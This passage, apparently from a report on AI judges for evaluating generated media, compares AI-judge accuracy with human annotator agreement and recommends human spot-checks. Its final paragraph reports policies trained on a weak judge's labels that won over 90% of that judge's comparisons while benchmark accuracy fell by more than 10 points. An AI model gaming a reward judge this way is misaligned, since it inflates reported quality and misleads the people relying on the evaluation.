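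For images, the automatic judge in *Autoregressive Mosaics* agreed with a single annotator slightly more often than two annotators agreed with each other. Human disagreement limits how high such figures can go. *EditReward* used ImagenHub, a test of edited images on which different people's scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.42. A low correlation between an AI judge and one person therefore does not prove that the judge is bad.

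In the study by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt or a search tool picked the text answer without planted errors about as often as non-experts who expressed a preference. Judging text about images was harder for models of that generation. The best reached 72% accuracy on the 5,211 expert-labelled pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), and most struggled with reasoning and safety. Newer models may do considerably better.

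This evidence suggests that AI models can do much of the checking of prompts and searchable facts, while people should judge motion, physical plausibility and taste. People should also judge sound, because most AI video evaluators judge silent clips, according to *Omni-Judge* (2026). People should check a random sample of the AI labels as well as the uncertain ones, since a model can give a wrong label with high confidence.

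People should also judge the final test. When Oh and colleagues trained policies on a weak judge's labels, some won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. With the budget's invented figures, 400 new comparisons would take about four and a half hours. Since annotators are wrong 25% of the time, even a perfect reward model would agree with only about 75% of their votes, and a test of this size would measure the agreement rate to within about 4 points.
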